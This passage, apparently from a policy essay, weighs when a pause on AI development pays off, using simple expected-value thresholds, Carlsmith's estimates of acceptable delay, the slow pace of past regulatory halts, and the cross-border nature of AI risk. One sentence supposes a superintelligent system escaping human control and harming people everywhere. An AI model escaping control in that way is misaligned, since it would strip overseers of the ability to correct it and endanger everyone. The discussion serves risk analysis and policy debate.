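The pause is worthwhile only if the chance is greater than one in six. If extensions raised the loss from pausing to 40, the chance would have to be greater than two in three. New rules would be as valuable as a test if they stopped the dangerous system and allowed the safe one.

The test also has to change what the government does. Switzerland's research program found GM crops safe, but Parliament extended the moratorium for other reasons. If a government would build the system whatever the test found, perhaps because it feared a rival, q would effectively be zero and the pause would only leave it 10 worse off.

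Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, supports restraint for a similar reason. Safety research takes time, and a society that can't slow down when it finds a serious danger can't act on that knowledge. Carlsmith therefore especially emphasizes "building the brakes," so that governments can stop AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears.

Carlsmith also estimates how much a delay must lower the chance of an AI catastrophe to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, a year's delay must lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a delay of a few years would easily meet this threshold, but a delay of decades might not. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who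 considered only people alive today and generally found that they would benefit from a delay of at most a few years.

This calculation assumes an ideal pause that works everywhere and ends when it should. Carlsmith worries most that, in practice, international restraint could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly run pause could also cause a political backlash without making AI safer. He is also wary of demanding something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes, because delay keeps adding to other risks.

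### Speed and borders

Earlier halts are a poor guide to how long a government would have to write rules for AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 and that preventing a catastrophe may require a pause or aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. India took 50 months to replace its halt on drones with rules. Jurkovic's forecast may well be too early, but even if superintelligence took twice as long to arrive, a regulator working at India's pace would finish too late.

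Past halts also mostly dealt with harms that stayed in the country where the technology was used. When Denmark shut out Uber, unlicensed drivers in other countries posed no danger to passengers in Copenhagen. Research on dangerous viruses is more comparable to AI, because a virus that escaped from a foreign laboratory could infect people in a country that had stopped such research. A superintelligent system that escaped human control could likewise harm people everywhere, including in a country that had paused.

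In the numerical example, suppose that whenever the system is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that another country builds it anyway and the harm reaches everyone. A reliable test would then leave the pausing country with 80 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 300 = 50 instead of 80. The pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting such a test were better than one in three, twice the previous threshold. An agreement that stopped the other country from building a system that failed the test would bring the threshold back to one in six.
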